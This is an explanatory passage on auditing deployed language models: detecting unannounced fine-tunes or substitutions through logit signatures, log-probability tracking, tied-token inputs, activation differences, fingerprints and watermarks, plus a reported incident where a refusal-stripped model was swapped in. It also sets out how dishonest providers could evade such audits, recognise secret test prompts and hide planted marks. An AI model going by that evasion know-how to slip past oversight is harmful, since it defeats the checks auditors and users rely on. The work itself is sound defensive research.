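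Anyone who has learned the subspace from an endpoint can also make up lists that lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) adds a second condition that is much harder to fake. Nearly all current models normalise their activations to a fixed length just before the last matrix. The activations therefore lie on a sphere, which the last matrix stretches and rotates into a high-dimensional ellipse.

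In the example, normalisation would require a² + b² = 1. The logits 1.2, 0.8, 2.0 and 0.4 satisfy this, since a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. A forger who knew only the linear rules might produce 1.2, 0.5, 1.7 and 0.7. These obey both rules, but a² + b² is 0.61, so the point is not on the ellipse. When Finlayson and colleagues tested four open-weight models, each model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to the other models' ellipses. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it.

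An outsider using known methods can forge such a list only by reconstructing the ellipse from the endpoint's outputs, which takes roughly d²/2 full lists. Collecting them at OpenAI's September 2025 prices would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, a small model, about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The time to fit the ellipse grows with d⁶, so doubling d makes it 64 times longer. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolate from small cases that the fit for a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors, though they can't rule out a faster method.

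Checking a list of log-probabilities against a known ellipse takes little compute and requires only the model's final layer. A developer could give that layer to a regulator and keep the rest of the weights secret. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using this check to settle disputes in which a user says a model gave a harmful answer and the provider denies it.

The signature is less useful against a dishonest provider. A provider that hosts the reference model can run any activations through its final layer, including ones from a cheaper model, and the resulting list will lie on the ellipse. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. Someone could also save genuine lists and rearrange them to fit a text that the model never wrote.

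Even when the provider is honest, a matching ellipse verifies only the final layer. Finlayson and colleagues expect quantization not to affect the signature, because it usually leaves that layer at full precision. In their 2024 paper, they point out that if the log-probabilities change while the subspace stays the same, the provider has either changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned other parts of the model. For example, a fine-tune that removes a model's refusals can leave the final layer unchanged, so that every output still lies on the recorded ellipse. An auditor therefore has to compare the log-probabilities as well.

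## Detecting an unannounced fine-tune

An outside auditor who has no copy of a closed model can still compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. On evaluation day, the auditor sends a fixed set of prompts many times and saves the answers as a baseline. The auditor then repeats the prompts hourly or daily and tests whether the new answers could have come from the same distribution.

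The baseline has to come from the model that the evaluators tested. If the auditor first queries the public endpoint a week later, the provider may already have fine-tuned the model, and monitoring would only detect changes made after that. The evaluated copy may also run on different machines from the public service, so the auditor should take a baseline from each while their hashes match. The requests should cover busy and quiet hours, because the load on a server affects rounding.

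### Tracking one token's log-probabilities

An auditor who ran the MMD test every hour at GPT-4.1's prices would pay about $146 a year per endpoint and still miss many small changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost to $0.14. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and save the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Rounding shifts these numbers from one request to the next, so they average each token's log-probability over several requests. If āᵢ is token i's average in the baseline and b̄ᵢ is its later average, the test statistic for n tokens is

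S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

In the first section's example, a little training lowered one of three logits from 2 to 1.9. The log-probabilities move from −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408 to −0.442, −1.342 and −2.342, so S is 0.055. A permutation test then estimates how often rounding alone would produce a value this large.

To find the smallest detectable change, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They could detect a single training step on one conversation by sending ten requests before the change and ten after. Their method's overall AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for MMD and 0.878 for a test based on 100 algebra questions, which would cost $332 a year.

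Low-rank adapters were much harder to detect with every method. In a small Qwen model, 256 steps of adapter training moved the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. But Chauvin and colleagues used the same very low learning rate for both. Developers usually train adapters at higher rates, which moves the weights further.

They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The providers Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

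These 37 cases provide little evidence about light fine-tunes, because Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The example's S of 0.055 would not have counted. They also compared each day's answers only with those of the day before, so a series of small updates could pass unnoticed. An auditor can avoid this by also comparing each day's answers with the evaluation-day baseline.

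The method works only on endpoints that return log-probabilities, which made up 23% of those reachable on OpenRouter. Providers' rules can also make it more expensive. For example, in September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter.

### Inputs at which two tokens tie

For endpoints that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts at which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. They call these border inputs. If the first token's logit exceeds the second's by d, the model picks the first token with probability

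p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose a fine-tune changes d by a small amount δ. The probability then changes by about δp(1 − p)/T, while the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p). Dividing the squared change by the variance gives the strength of the signal per request:

SNR² = δ² p(1 − p) / T²

When the two tokens tie, p is 1/2 and the signal is δ²/(4T²), which grows without limit as the temperature falls. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², so the signal falls to zero. For example, at T = 0.01, changing d from 0 to 0.1 raises the first token's probability from 50% to 99.995%. If the first token already led by 1, the model would return it almost every time before and after the change.

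Exact ties should almost never occur, but limited numerical precision and varying batches make near-ties behave like ties. Chauvin and colleagues find prompts that produce these near-ties by sending random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints. They then send five of these prompts 50 times each to set a baseline, and three times each for every later check.

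Chauvin and colleagues average the difference from the baseline over five prompts, because three answers to one prompt are too few to show a change. An unchanged model that returns each of two tokens half the time will give three identical answers to one prompt in one check out of four, but it will do so on all five prompts in only about one check out of 1,024.

In tests on nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters, this method had an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method had an AUC of 0.88 but cost $67. In detecting a single step of fine-tuning, the new method had an AUC of 0.87.

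Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They had earlier monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one change, showing that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one.

The idea of choosing inputs for their sensitivity is older than chatbots. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, tested image classifiers stored in the cloud. A small change ΔW in the weights changes a classifier's output f by about the gradient ∂f/∂W times ΔW. The auditor does not know ΔW in advance, so He and colleagues start from an ordinary image x₀ and adjust it to make the gradient as large as possible:

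v = argmaxₓ ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²  subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the image looking natural. A single image can still miss a change, because when a hidden unit outputs zero, small changes to the weights leading out of it have no effect. He et al. therefore select a few images that together activate as many units as possible. With fewer than ten images, they detected over 99% of the alterations they tried, even when the classifier returned only its top label.

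Computing the gradient requires the weights, but an outsider can find border inputs without them, by trial and error. He et al. expected that a provider would not recognise their natural-looking images as tests, but *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) reports that the sensitivity of such inputs can help a dishonest provider recognise them.

### Fine-tune or software update

Neither of the methods by Chauvin and colleagues can distinguish a fine-tune from a change of chips or software. Cankaya found that a software update alone can change activations by several per cent, so small changes are especially ambiguous.

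The pattern of the change can help. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, so the provider had probably changed the tokenizer. *servseal*, an open-source tool, compares the model's full next-token distributions before and after a change. It measures their Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common:

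H(p, q) = √(1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ))

It also records how often the most likely token stays the same. The developer measured both on GPT-2, a small model from 2019:

| Change | Mean Hellinger distance | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Temperature raised from 1 to 1.05 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Least likely tokens excluded (the last 5% of probability) | 0.15 | 100% |
| 16-bit instead of 32-bit weights | 0.04 | 96.1% |
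| 8-bit weights | 0.17 | 77.3% |
| A smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2 | 0.27 | 62.8% |
| Wrong chat template | 0.91 | 3.7% |

A changed sampling setting leaves the order of the tokens intact, while a wrong template disrupts it almost completely. The changes in the table's rows between these two are harder to tell apart, and the developer warns that a substitute model can look like aggressive quantization. The table doesn't include a fine-tune, but a light fine-tune could easily resemble the change to 16-bit weights.

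An auditor who has the reference model can settle the question by running it with the provider's new software. If this reproduces the new numbers, the update explains them. Without the reference model, the auditor can check whether the provider's other models shifted at the same time, since a software update would probably affect several of them, while a fine-tune would affect one. This is only circumstantial evidence, so the auditor should also ask the provider for a dated record of its software and weights.

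### Testing every hour

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce about 438 false alarms a year if an auditor runs it every hour. If the hourly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect in the monitoring of AI systems that companies use to grade other models' answers. A common method, which repeats a 5% test after every new observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

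The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0000057 for a year of hourly tests. With ten requests before and ten after, a permutation test cannot reach this threshold. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 answers into two groups of ten, and swapping the groups gives the same S, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.000011. The auditor would need more requests per test.

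An e-process avoids this problem by accumulating evidence over time, and it works like a series of bets. Suppose a border input returns tokens A and B equally often in the baseline. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, split equally between a bet on A and a bet on B. Each answer multiplies the bet on the returned token by 1.8 and the other bet by 0.2. If the tokens are still equally likely, each bet's average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. If a fine-tune has made the model always choose A, seven answers raise the total to 1.8⁷/2, or about 31.

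The auditor raises the alarm when the total reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate α of 5%. As *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) explains, this limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α, even if the auditor checks after every answer and never stops.

That guarantee depends on the null hypothesis being accurate. Suppose heavy traffic makes an unchanged model return A 80% of the time. Ten answers then typically contain eight As and two Bs, which multiply the half on A by 1.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 4.4. The total keeps growing at this rate, and the auditor will eventually accuse an honest provider. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports a similar failure on real forecasting data, where detectors of this kind raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. It recommends first counting the alarms on data known to be clean. An auditor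 would do this by running the monitor for some weeks on a copy of the model that nobody is changing.

A check with an AUC of 0.9 gives a changed model a worse score than an unchanged one nine times out of ten, which is far too unreliable for an hourly alarm. But a lasting fine-tune affects every later check, so the auditor can accumulate evidence from many weaker checks instead of relying on a single, very sensitive one.

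### What the fine-tune changed

After an alarm, the auditor still has to find out what the provider trained the model to do. The weight differences described earlier show where the model changed but not what the change was about. An auditor with access to both models can compare their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this using random web text unrelated to the fine-tune.

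They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 texts and subtracted the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. They then averaged the differences over all the texts:

δ̄ⱼ = average over texts of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the list of activations at token j. Differences that depend on the particular text mostly cancel, while a shift that the fine-tune adds to every text remains.

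One way to interpret δ̄ⱼ is to convert it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the highest-scoring tokens included "Culinary". Another way is to add a multiple of δ̄ⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added. Minder and colleagues did this to a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

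GPT-5 was given these results and up to five prompts to both models, and asked to work out the purpose of 33 fine-tunes. It identified the broad subject in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no activation differences. It did less well on details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the fine-tunes, compared with 1% without the differences.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always treating cake-related words as more likely, even when the text is about something else. When they removed this shift from the activations, the models predicted their training data less well, and two of the three tested became better at predicting unrelated text.

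The explanation also implies that the method works less well when the training data is varied. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, GPT-5 no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A provider could therefore change a model considerably by updating it with varied data, without leaving a readable shift.

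*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), a later method, works better on mixed data and needs only the two models' logits. It finds the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position in a set of ordinary texts, then counts which tokens appear most often. Kocher and colleagues tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to have 52 odd preferences and hide them. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, and matched at least a third of the preferences. One preference concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour tokens appeared only with Spanish or multilingual texts. An auditor worried about weapons or self-harm should therefore include texts on those subjects. Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 preferences when they matched the tokens to them, which is easier than guessing an unknown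 preference from a list of words.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn the differences into sentences instead of lists of tokens. For most of the test models that had learned to conceal a secret word, the sentences named it.

A hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger is harder to find. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested methods based on weights, activations and outputs on such models, and found that each could fail if the trainer had tried to hide the change. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model, so a high ranking showed only that the trigger had appeared in training, not that the model had a hidden behaviour. An auditor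 needs similar controls before accusing a provider.

### The Prime Intellect incident

On 8 November 2026, an intruder replaced a model at Prime Intellect, whose researchers had developed TOPLOC. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, the replacement was a publicly available copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that someone had modified to stop it refusing requests. It answered users for 53 hours. The intruder left the chat template, tokenizer and serving configuration unchanged.

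The modified weights did as well as the originals on GPQA Diamond and on τ-bench, a test of using tools to help customers, so an auditor who monitored only capability scores would not have noticed the change. But the modified copy refused far fewer harmful requests: 1 of 100 in JailbreakBench, compared with 98 for the original; 2 of 313 in StrongREJECT, compared with 304; and none of 240 in HarmBench, compared with 198.

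Checking the weight files against a recorded hash would have exposed the replacement. Outsiders could also have prepared a reference by running DeepSeek's published weights in vLLM. They would have needed the right version, since Vercel's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 Ultrafast now available on AI Gateway* lists one variant under its own name. Re-running old answers would have been harder. Prime Intellect does not log requests, so only customers could have kept copies.

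One or two harmful requests would have been enough to detect the change from outside. On JailbreakBench, the original model answers 2% of harmful requests and the modified one answers 99%. If the auditor sends one of these requests at random and raises the alarm when the model answers it, the false-alarm rate is 2% and the power is 99%. The original model answers 17.5% of HarmBench prompts, so the auditor would need to send two and raise the alarm only if the model answers both, which lowers the false-alarm rate to about 3%.

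One request an hour would produce about 175 false alarms a year. If the auditor sends three an hour and raises the alarm only when the model answers all three, the expected number falls to 0.07 a year, provided the answers are independent. The power is still 97%, so this monitor would probably have detected the replacement within an hour. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change at a border input only if it lasted at least four days, which would have excluded this replacement.

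Prime Intellect describes the intruder as having replaced "a deployment behind" the endpoint, so other deployments may have continued to serve the original. If a share p of requests still reached the original model, the probability that the endpoint answered a harmful request was

c = 0.02p + 0.99(1 − p)

The next table shows how many requests a single test needs to reach at least about 80% power with a false-alarm rate of at most about 5%.

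| Requests reaching the modified model | Harmful requests answered | Requests needed | Answers that trigger the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 50.5% | 5 | 2 |
| One in ten | 11.7% | 36 | 3 |
| One in a hundred | 3.0% | About 1,600 | About 42 |

At three requests an hour, the auditor would make 36 requests in 12 hours but would need 22 days to make 1,600. A change that affected 1% of the traffic would probably have ended before the auditor detected it.

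The auditor can improve on this by choosing prompts that the original model always refuses. One answer would then be enough to raise an alarm, and about 160 requests would give 80% power even if only 1% of the traffic were affected. To justify this rule, the auditor would have to run the prompts thousands of times on the original model, because if that model answered even once in a thousand requests, about 15% of such tests would raise a false alarm.

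If the auditor uses another AI model to decide whether each answer is a refusal, an unannounced update to that model could look like a change at the endpoint. To detect this, Li keeps a fixed set of answers labelled by people and has the grading model rescore them at regular intervals. The labels never change, so if the scores drift from them, the grader has changed. This method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 test runs with a real update to a grading model.

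The table also assumes that each request has the same chance of reaching the modified model. A provider may instead send all of one customer's requests to the same machines, so requests from a single account could all miss the modified model, however many there were. The auditor should therefore spread the requests over several accounts and regions.

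## Planted fingerprints and watermarks

The tests described so far use traits that a model already has. A developer can also plant a trait to recognise the model later. Researchers call planted traits fingerprints or watermarks, and use both names for three techniques: training a model to give set replies to secret prompts, writing a signal into its weights, and favouring some words over others in the text it generates.

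Most of these methods were designed for ownership disputes, in which a developer looks for its mark in a model that someone else may have copied, and the copier wants to hide it. A provider under audit instead wants the auditor to find the mark, because it would support the claim that the evaluated model is still running.

### Secret prompts with planted replies

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted ten secret prompts in each of eleven models. Each prompt was a jumble of characters from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The planted reply was always the Japanese word for hedgehog. They trained each model on these ten prompts and 50 ordinary instructions, five for each secret prompt, which were included to keep it from producing nonsense in response to other prompts.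 Training a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters took less than a minute on one chip.

To test a suspect model, the developer sends the n prompts and counts how many return the planted reply. Xu and colleagues required all of them to match. Their most durable version kept all ten replies in all 51 models they made by further fine-tuning, but the developer needs the suspect's weights to run the test. A version that works through an endpoint kept every reply in 11 of 12 fine-tuned models and 75% in the other.

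A provider could easily recognise such strange prompts. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore used ordinary English sentences of about 16 tokens as prompts. To get a sensible but unusual reply, they ranked the possible next tokens from most to least probable, skipped the ones that made up the first 80% of the probability, and picked one of the next three at random. They then trained the model on these pairs. To protect its other abilities, they moved the weights three quarters of the way back towards their original values after each step, and made a quarter of the training data ordinary text.

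An unmarked model will sometimes give such a reply by chance. If it does so with probability q for each prompt, independently, the probability of at least k matches among n prompts is

P(K ≥ k) = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. Suppose seven of ten secret prompts return the planted reply. Because the developer picked each reply at random from three candidates, a model trained without these pairs should match at most a third of the time. With q = 1/3,

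P(K ≥ 7) = (960 + 180 + 20 + 1) / 59,049 = 2.0%

Nasery and colleagues give a simpler upper limit, exp(−2(k − n/3)²/n), which is 6.8% here. Both figures are pessimistic, because the planted replies had probabilities far below 0.1 on most of the unmarked public models they measured. Even at q = 0.1, the chance of seven matches is about 1 in 110,000.

If an unrelated model returns the planted replies, a developer looking for stolen copies gets a false alarm, and an auditor who treats a match as proof of identity accepts the wrong model. A low rate of such matches doesn't protect honest providers, who could fail the audit if the reference model doesn't return its own planted replies.

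An auditor needs many fingerprints because a provider can record a secret prompt the first time it arrives, which makes the prompt useless for later tests. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods, without a significant loss on six standard benchmarks. With that many, an auditor could send ten new ones every day for more than six years.

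### What survives a fine-tune

Nasery and colleagues also measured how many replies remained after various changes. The figures in the table are for 1,024 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B. The fine-tune used Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers.

| Change | Planted replies still returned |
|---|---|
| None | 99.2% |
| Fine-tune on Alpaca | 77% |
| Weights averaged equally with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.1% |
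| Added system prompt | 55.1% |
| Added system prompt, after planting with varied system prompts | 98.5% |

With 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% survived the fine-tune. This durability is a problem for an auditor checking whether a model has been changed. If each reply has a 77% chance of surviving, a fine-tuned copy returns at least seven of ten replies about 82% of the time, so an auditor who accepted seven matches as proof that the model was unchanged would usually pass it.

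The auditor could instead require nearly all the planted replies, since an unchanged model returns 99% of them. This would catch the Alpaca fine-tune, but it could also flag an honest provider who had only added a system prompt. Other fine-tunes would still pass. The model lost fewer replies when it was trained on less data, or on mathematical data, which was less like the secret prompts. A short fine-tune that removes refusals might leave almost every planted reply intact. To detect training, an auditor needs inputs whose answers change easily, such as the border inputs in the previous section.

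Planting the prompts also requires fine-tuning the model, which changes the weights and therefore their hash, so the evaluators have to test the marked version. If the provider plants the prompts, it knows all the prompt-response pairs and can train them into a substitute in minutes. If the auditor plants them, the provider has to agree to deploy weights that an outsider has altered, and must not learn the prompts.

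Whoever chooses the prompts can also abuse that choice. *Scalable Fingerprinting* proposes deriving each reply from a secret key and the prompt, so that nobody can pick convenient prompt-reply pairs afterwards. *FIT-Print* (2025) shows that a dishonest developer can claim someone else's model by searching for "easy" test inputs on which many models agree. A provider who could choose the audit's test inputs could use the same trick to pass off a substitute as the reference model. *FIT-Print* makes this harder by requiring the outputs to match a specific signature instead of just resembling another model's.

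Registering the evidence in advance also helps. In *RAI2* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023), the owner sends a trusted third party a commitment, a short value that binds the owner to a particular model without revealing it. The third party can later query a suspect model and check who registered first. *RAI2* lists among its threats a cloud host that quietly compresses or fine-tunes a customer's model, but its similarity score counts a fine-tuned copy as the same model. The score classified fine-tuned image models correctly 99.75% of the time.

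Planted marks help identify which copy of a model is in use. *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting* (2020) proposed giving each person who downloads an image generator a copy with a different fingerprint. *Scalable Fingerprinting* does the same for language models by assigning each secret prompt to a random subset of the copies. In a simulation with 2,048 copies, three hosts pooled their copies to avoid detection, and the developer could almost always identify at least one of them if there were more than 2,048 prompts in total. A regulator could use such marks to trace a leaked model to the company that leaked it, even if someone had since fine-tuned the model.

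### Signals written into the weights

To write a signal into the weights, a developer chooses a string of bits and a secret table X of random plus and minus signs, with one row for each bit. If wᵢ are the weights of one layer, bit j is

bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

During training, the developer adds a penalty for every wrong bit. Training then shifts many weights slightly until all the bits are right. Anyone with the table and the weights can read the bits by recomputing the sums.

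For example, the first row of the reference matrix in the file-comparison section was (0.83, −0.41, 0.27). With the secret signs (+, +, −), the sum is 0.83 − 0.41 − 0.27 = 0.15, so the bit is 1. To write a 0, the developer could change the row to (0.77, −0.47, 0.33), which makes the sum −0.03. The full fine-tune from that section would then add (0.02, −0.01, 0), which would change the sum to −0.02 and leave the bit at 0.

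An unrelated model matches each bit with a probability of one half, so it matches all 64 bits with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If the developer accepts 56 or more correct bits to allow for damage, an unrelated model passes with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion.

A weight watermark adds little to an audit, because anyone who can read it has the weights and can compare them with the recorded hash. The watermark is worse than the hash at detecting changes, since it often survives a fine-tune. It can also disappear when nothing important has changed, such as when a provider reorders the hidden units and the signs in the watermark's key, X, no longer line up with the right weights.

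### Signals in generated text

A text watermark usually changes how the software picks tokens and does not change the weights. In a common design, a secret key and the previous token determine which part of the vocabulary is "green" at each position. The software adds a small number δ to the logits of all green tokens before sampling. In the first section's example, with logits 2, 1 and 0, if only the second token is green and δ is 1, its probability rises from 24.5% to 46.8%.

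The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It counts the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and g of the text's T tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With half the vocabulary green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 gives a z-score of 4.2, and the chance of an unmarked text containing that many is about 1 in 100,000. This calculation treats the positions as independent, but repeated phrases produce the same pairs of tokens, so the detector should count each pair only once.

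A watermark test can show that someone with the key generated the text, but not which weights they used. Llama 3.1 405B and 70B share a vocabulary, so a provider could replace one with the other, apply the same key, and pass. The provider could also turn the watermark off while still running the reference model, so a missing watermark doesn't prove a substitution.

Some developers train the model itself to produce the watermark, which ties the signal more closely to the weights. But research cited in *Scalable Fingerprinting* found that a model trained on watermarked text can learn the watermark. A cheaper model trained to imitate the reference model's answers could therefore carry the same signal.

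### Whether marks withstand an adversary

Developers usually test their marks against ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or quantization. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested whether a hostile host could hide them. The host had the weights and knew the published marking method but not the secrets, and had to keep its answers useful to customers. The researchers tested ten marking methods on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly one to eight billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the mark could no longer be verified.

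| Methods | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Eight methods, including instructional fingerprints and *Scalable Fingerprinting* | 100% |
| EditMF, which plants invented facts about novels | 94% |
| A watermark trained into answers on one subject | 65% |

The abstract's claim that the attacks completely bypass all ten methods overstates the results for EditMF and the trained watermark. The attacks typically lower the model's score on four benchmarks by less than 10%. Several members of the team had also developed *Scalable Fingerprinting*, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weakness.

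Nasery and colleagues conclude that a mark's survival under ordinary fine-tuning is weak evidence that it will survive deliberate evasion. Marks that depended on one exact, memorised reply were the easiest to hide. The trained watermark was harder to hide, and a verifier could strengthen the test for it by collecting more answers.

These success rates measure how well a host can hide a mark, while a provider under audit would want to fake one. The study did not test forgery, but it found that a host could recognise the secret prompts of several methods. A provider that recognised them could pass the audit by using the reference model only for those prompts.

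### Comparing models without planting anything

A developer who has already released a model can't add a mark to the copies that others have downloaded. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare activations instead. They run the same 200 texts through both models and record the activations from one layer in tables X and Y, with a row for each text. They then calculate how similar each pair of texts looks to each model, and measure whether the two models agree:

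CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

HSIC measures how strongly two sets of similarities vary together. If each model had only one activation, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation between the models' activations across the texts. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and stays the same if someone reorders or rescales the activations. It can also compare models with different numbers of activations, so it works even after a developer has cut a model down.

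Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with models derived from it, including a chat version, a programming version and a 4-bit copy. The derived models' similarity to the original averaged 0.96 across layers, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. At layer 18, it averaged 0.997. An exact copy would score 1, so even extensive further training barely lowered the score. An auditor who has the activations can detect much smaller changes with a replay check, because it keeps the differences in order and scale that the similarity score discards.

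REEF is also less accurate at telling relatives apart. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested several methods on finding the direct parent of each of 22 models among 19 candidates. REEF ranked the right parent first for 15 models and in the top three for 21. The paper's own method, BReF, got all 22 right. BReF makes 13 small edits to each of 971 multiple-choice questions and records how the probabilities of the answers A, B, C and D change. For each pair of models, it selects the 25 questions to which both react most strongly and checks whether the two models' probabilities move in the same directions.

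BReF doesn't need activations, but it needs the probabilities of all four options and 13,594 requests per model. It also depends on the parent being in the list. When Zeng and colleagues compared scores for direct parents with scores for other members of the same family, the AUC fell to 0.897, so an auditor could not reliably use a fixed cutoff score to decide whether a particular model was the parent.

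For image generators, Ha, Ding and colleagues, in *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, find fine-tuned descendants using only queries.

### AuthPrint: a secret that the auditor keeps

Yao and Juarez (2025) designed *AuthPrint*, a fingerprinting method for image generators, specifically for audits. They assume that the provider may replace the certified model with a cheaper one and will try to make its images pass. A mark planted in the weights would be a poor defence, because a provider with both the marked and unmarked models could find it by comparing them. The auditor instead learns a secret test from the certified model's images, without changing the model.

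During certification, the auditor generates many images with the model and picks some pixel positions at random. The auditor then trains a neural network R to take a whole image and predict the values at those positions. The network learns how pixels depend on each other in this model's images, and should make larger errors on images from another model. For a new image x with l secret positions s₁ to s_l, the error is

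e = (1/l) Σᵢ (R(x)ᵢ − x_sᵢ)²

The auditor accepts the image if e is below a threshold. With three secret positions, e is 0.0001 if each prediction is off by 0.01, and 0.01 if each is off by 0.1. Yao and Juarez set the threshold so that 95% of genuine images pass, a false-alarm rate of 5% per image. They then measured how many images from substitutes also passed.

The test worked perfectly on StyleGAN2, an older generator that produces one type of image, such as faces. The substitutes had the same architecture but were trained on fewer images or with different settings. With 32 secret positions, no image from the four substitutes for the face model passed.

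Stable Diffusion, which draws whatever the user describes, was harder. The certified model was version 2.1 and the substitutes were versions 1.1 to 1.5. The results depended on how varied the prompts were:

| Prompts | Substitute images accepted |
|---|---|
| One detailed prompt, a Japanese café at night | Under 5% |
| Simple prompts such as "a man" or "a child" | About 10% |
| Varied prompts about people | Up to 65% |
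| Varied prompts on all subjects | Over 80% |

Training the network for the hardest of these experiments took about 240 hours on one H200 chip. Larger networks and more training images reduced the errors, so an auditor with more money could probably reduce them further.

Testing one image is nearly useless when 80% of substitute images pass, but the auditor can test many. Suppose the test rejects 5% of genuine images and 15% of a substitute's. If the auditor checks 100 images and raises an alarm when ten or more are rejected, the false-alarm rate is about 3%, and the auditor detects the substitute about 94% of the time. This works only if the prompts resemble those used in certification and the provider uses the substitute for most of them.

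AuthPrint also missed some compressed copies. It caught almost every image from a StyleGAN2 model after Yao and Juarez had deleted 62.5% of its weights. But it accepted many images from a 6-bit copy, even though their quality was clearly worse by a standard measure. It caught the 4-bit copy, but that copy's images were too poor for any provider to sell. The substitutes were differently trained or compressed models, so the results give little evidence about whether AuthPrint would catch a light fine-tune of the certified model.

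Yao and Juarez also tried to forge images by altering a substitute's output until it passed. They succeeded every time against two other detectors and never against AuthPrint. The provider in this test could not see the network or the secret positions. In the paper's first version, Yao and Juarez say that forgery would probably succeed if either leaked. They estimate that a provider would need on the order of 100,000 checks to find the auditor's 32 positions, so they recommend limiting how many images anyone can submit.

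The auditor must also have seen the right model at the start. Yao and Juarez assume that the provider shows the genuine model during certification, because of legal penalties and closer supervision. If the provider shows a different one, AuthPrint will recognise that model's images from then on. An auditor with access to the weights can reduce this risk by checking the hash of the recorded files, loading them on a machine, and generating the training images there.

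## Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs of each answer

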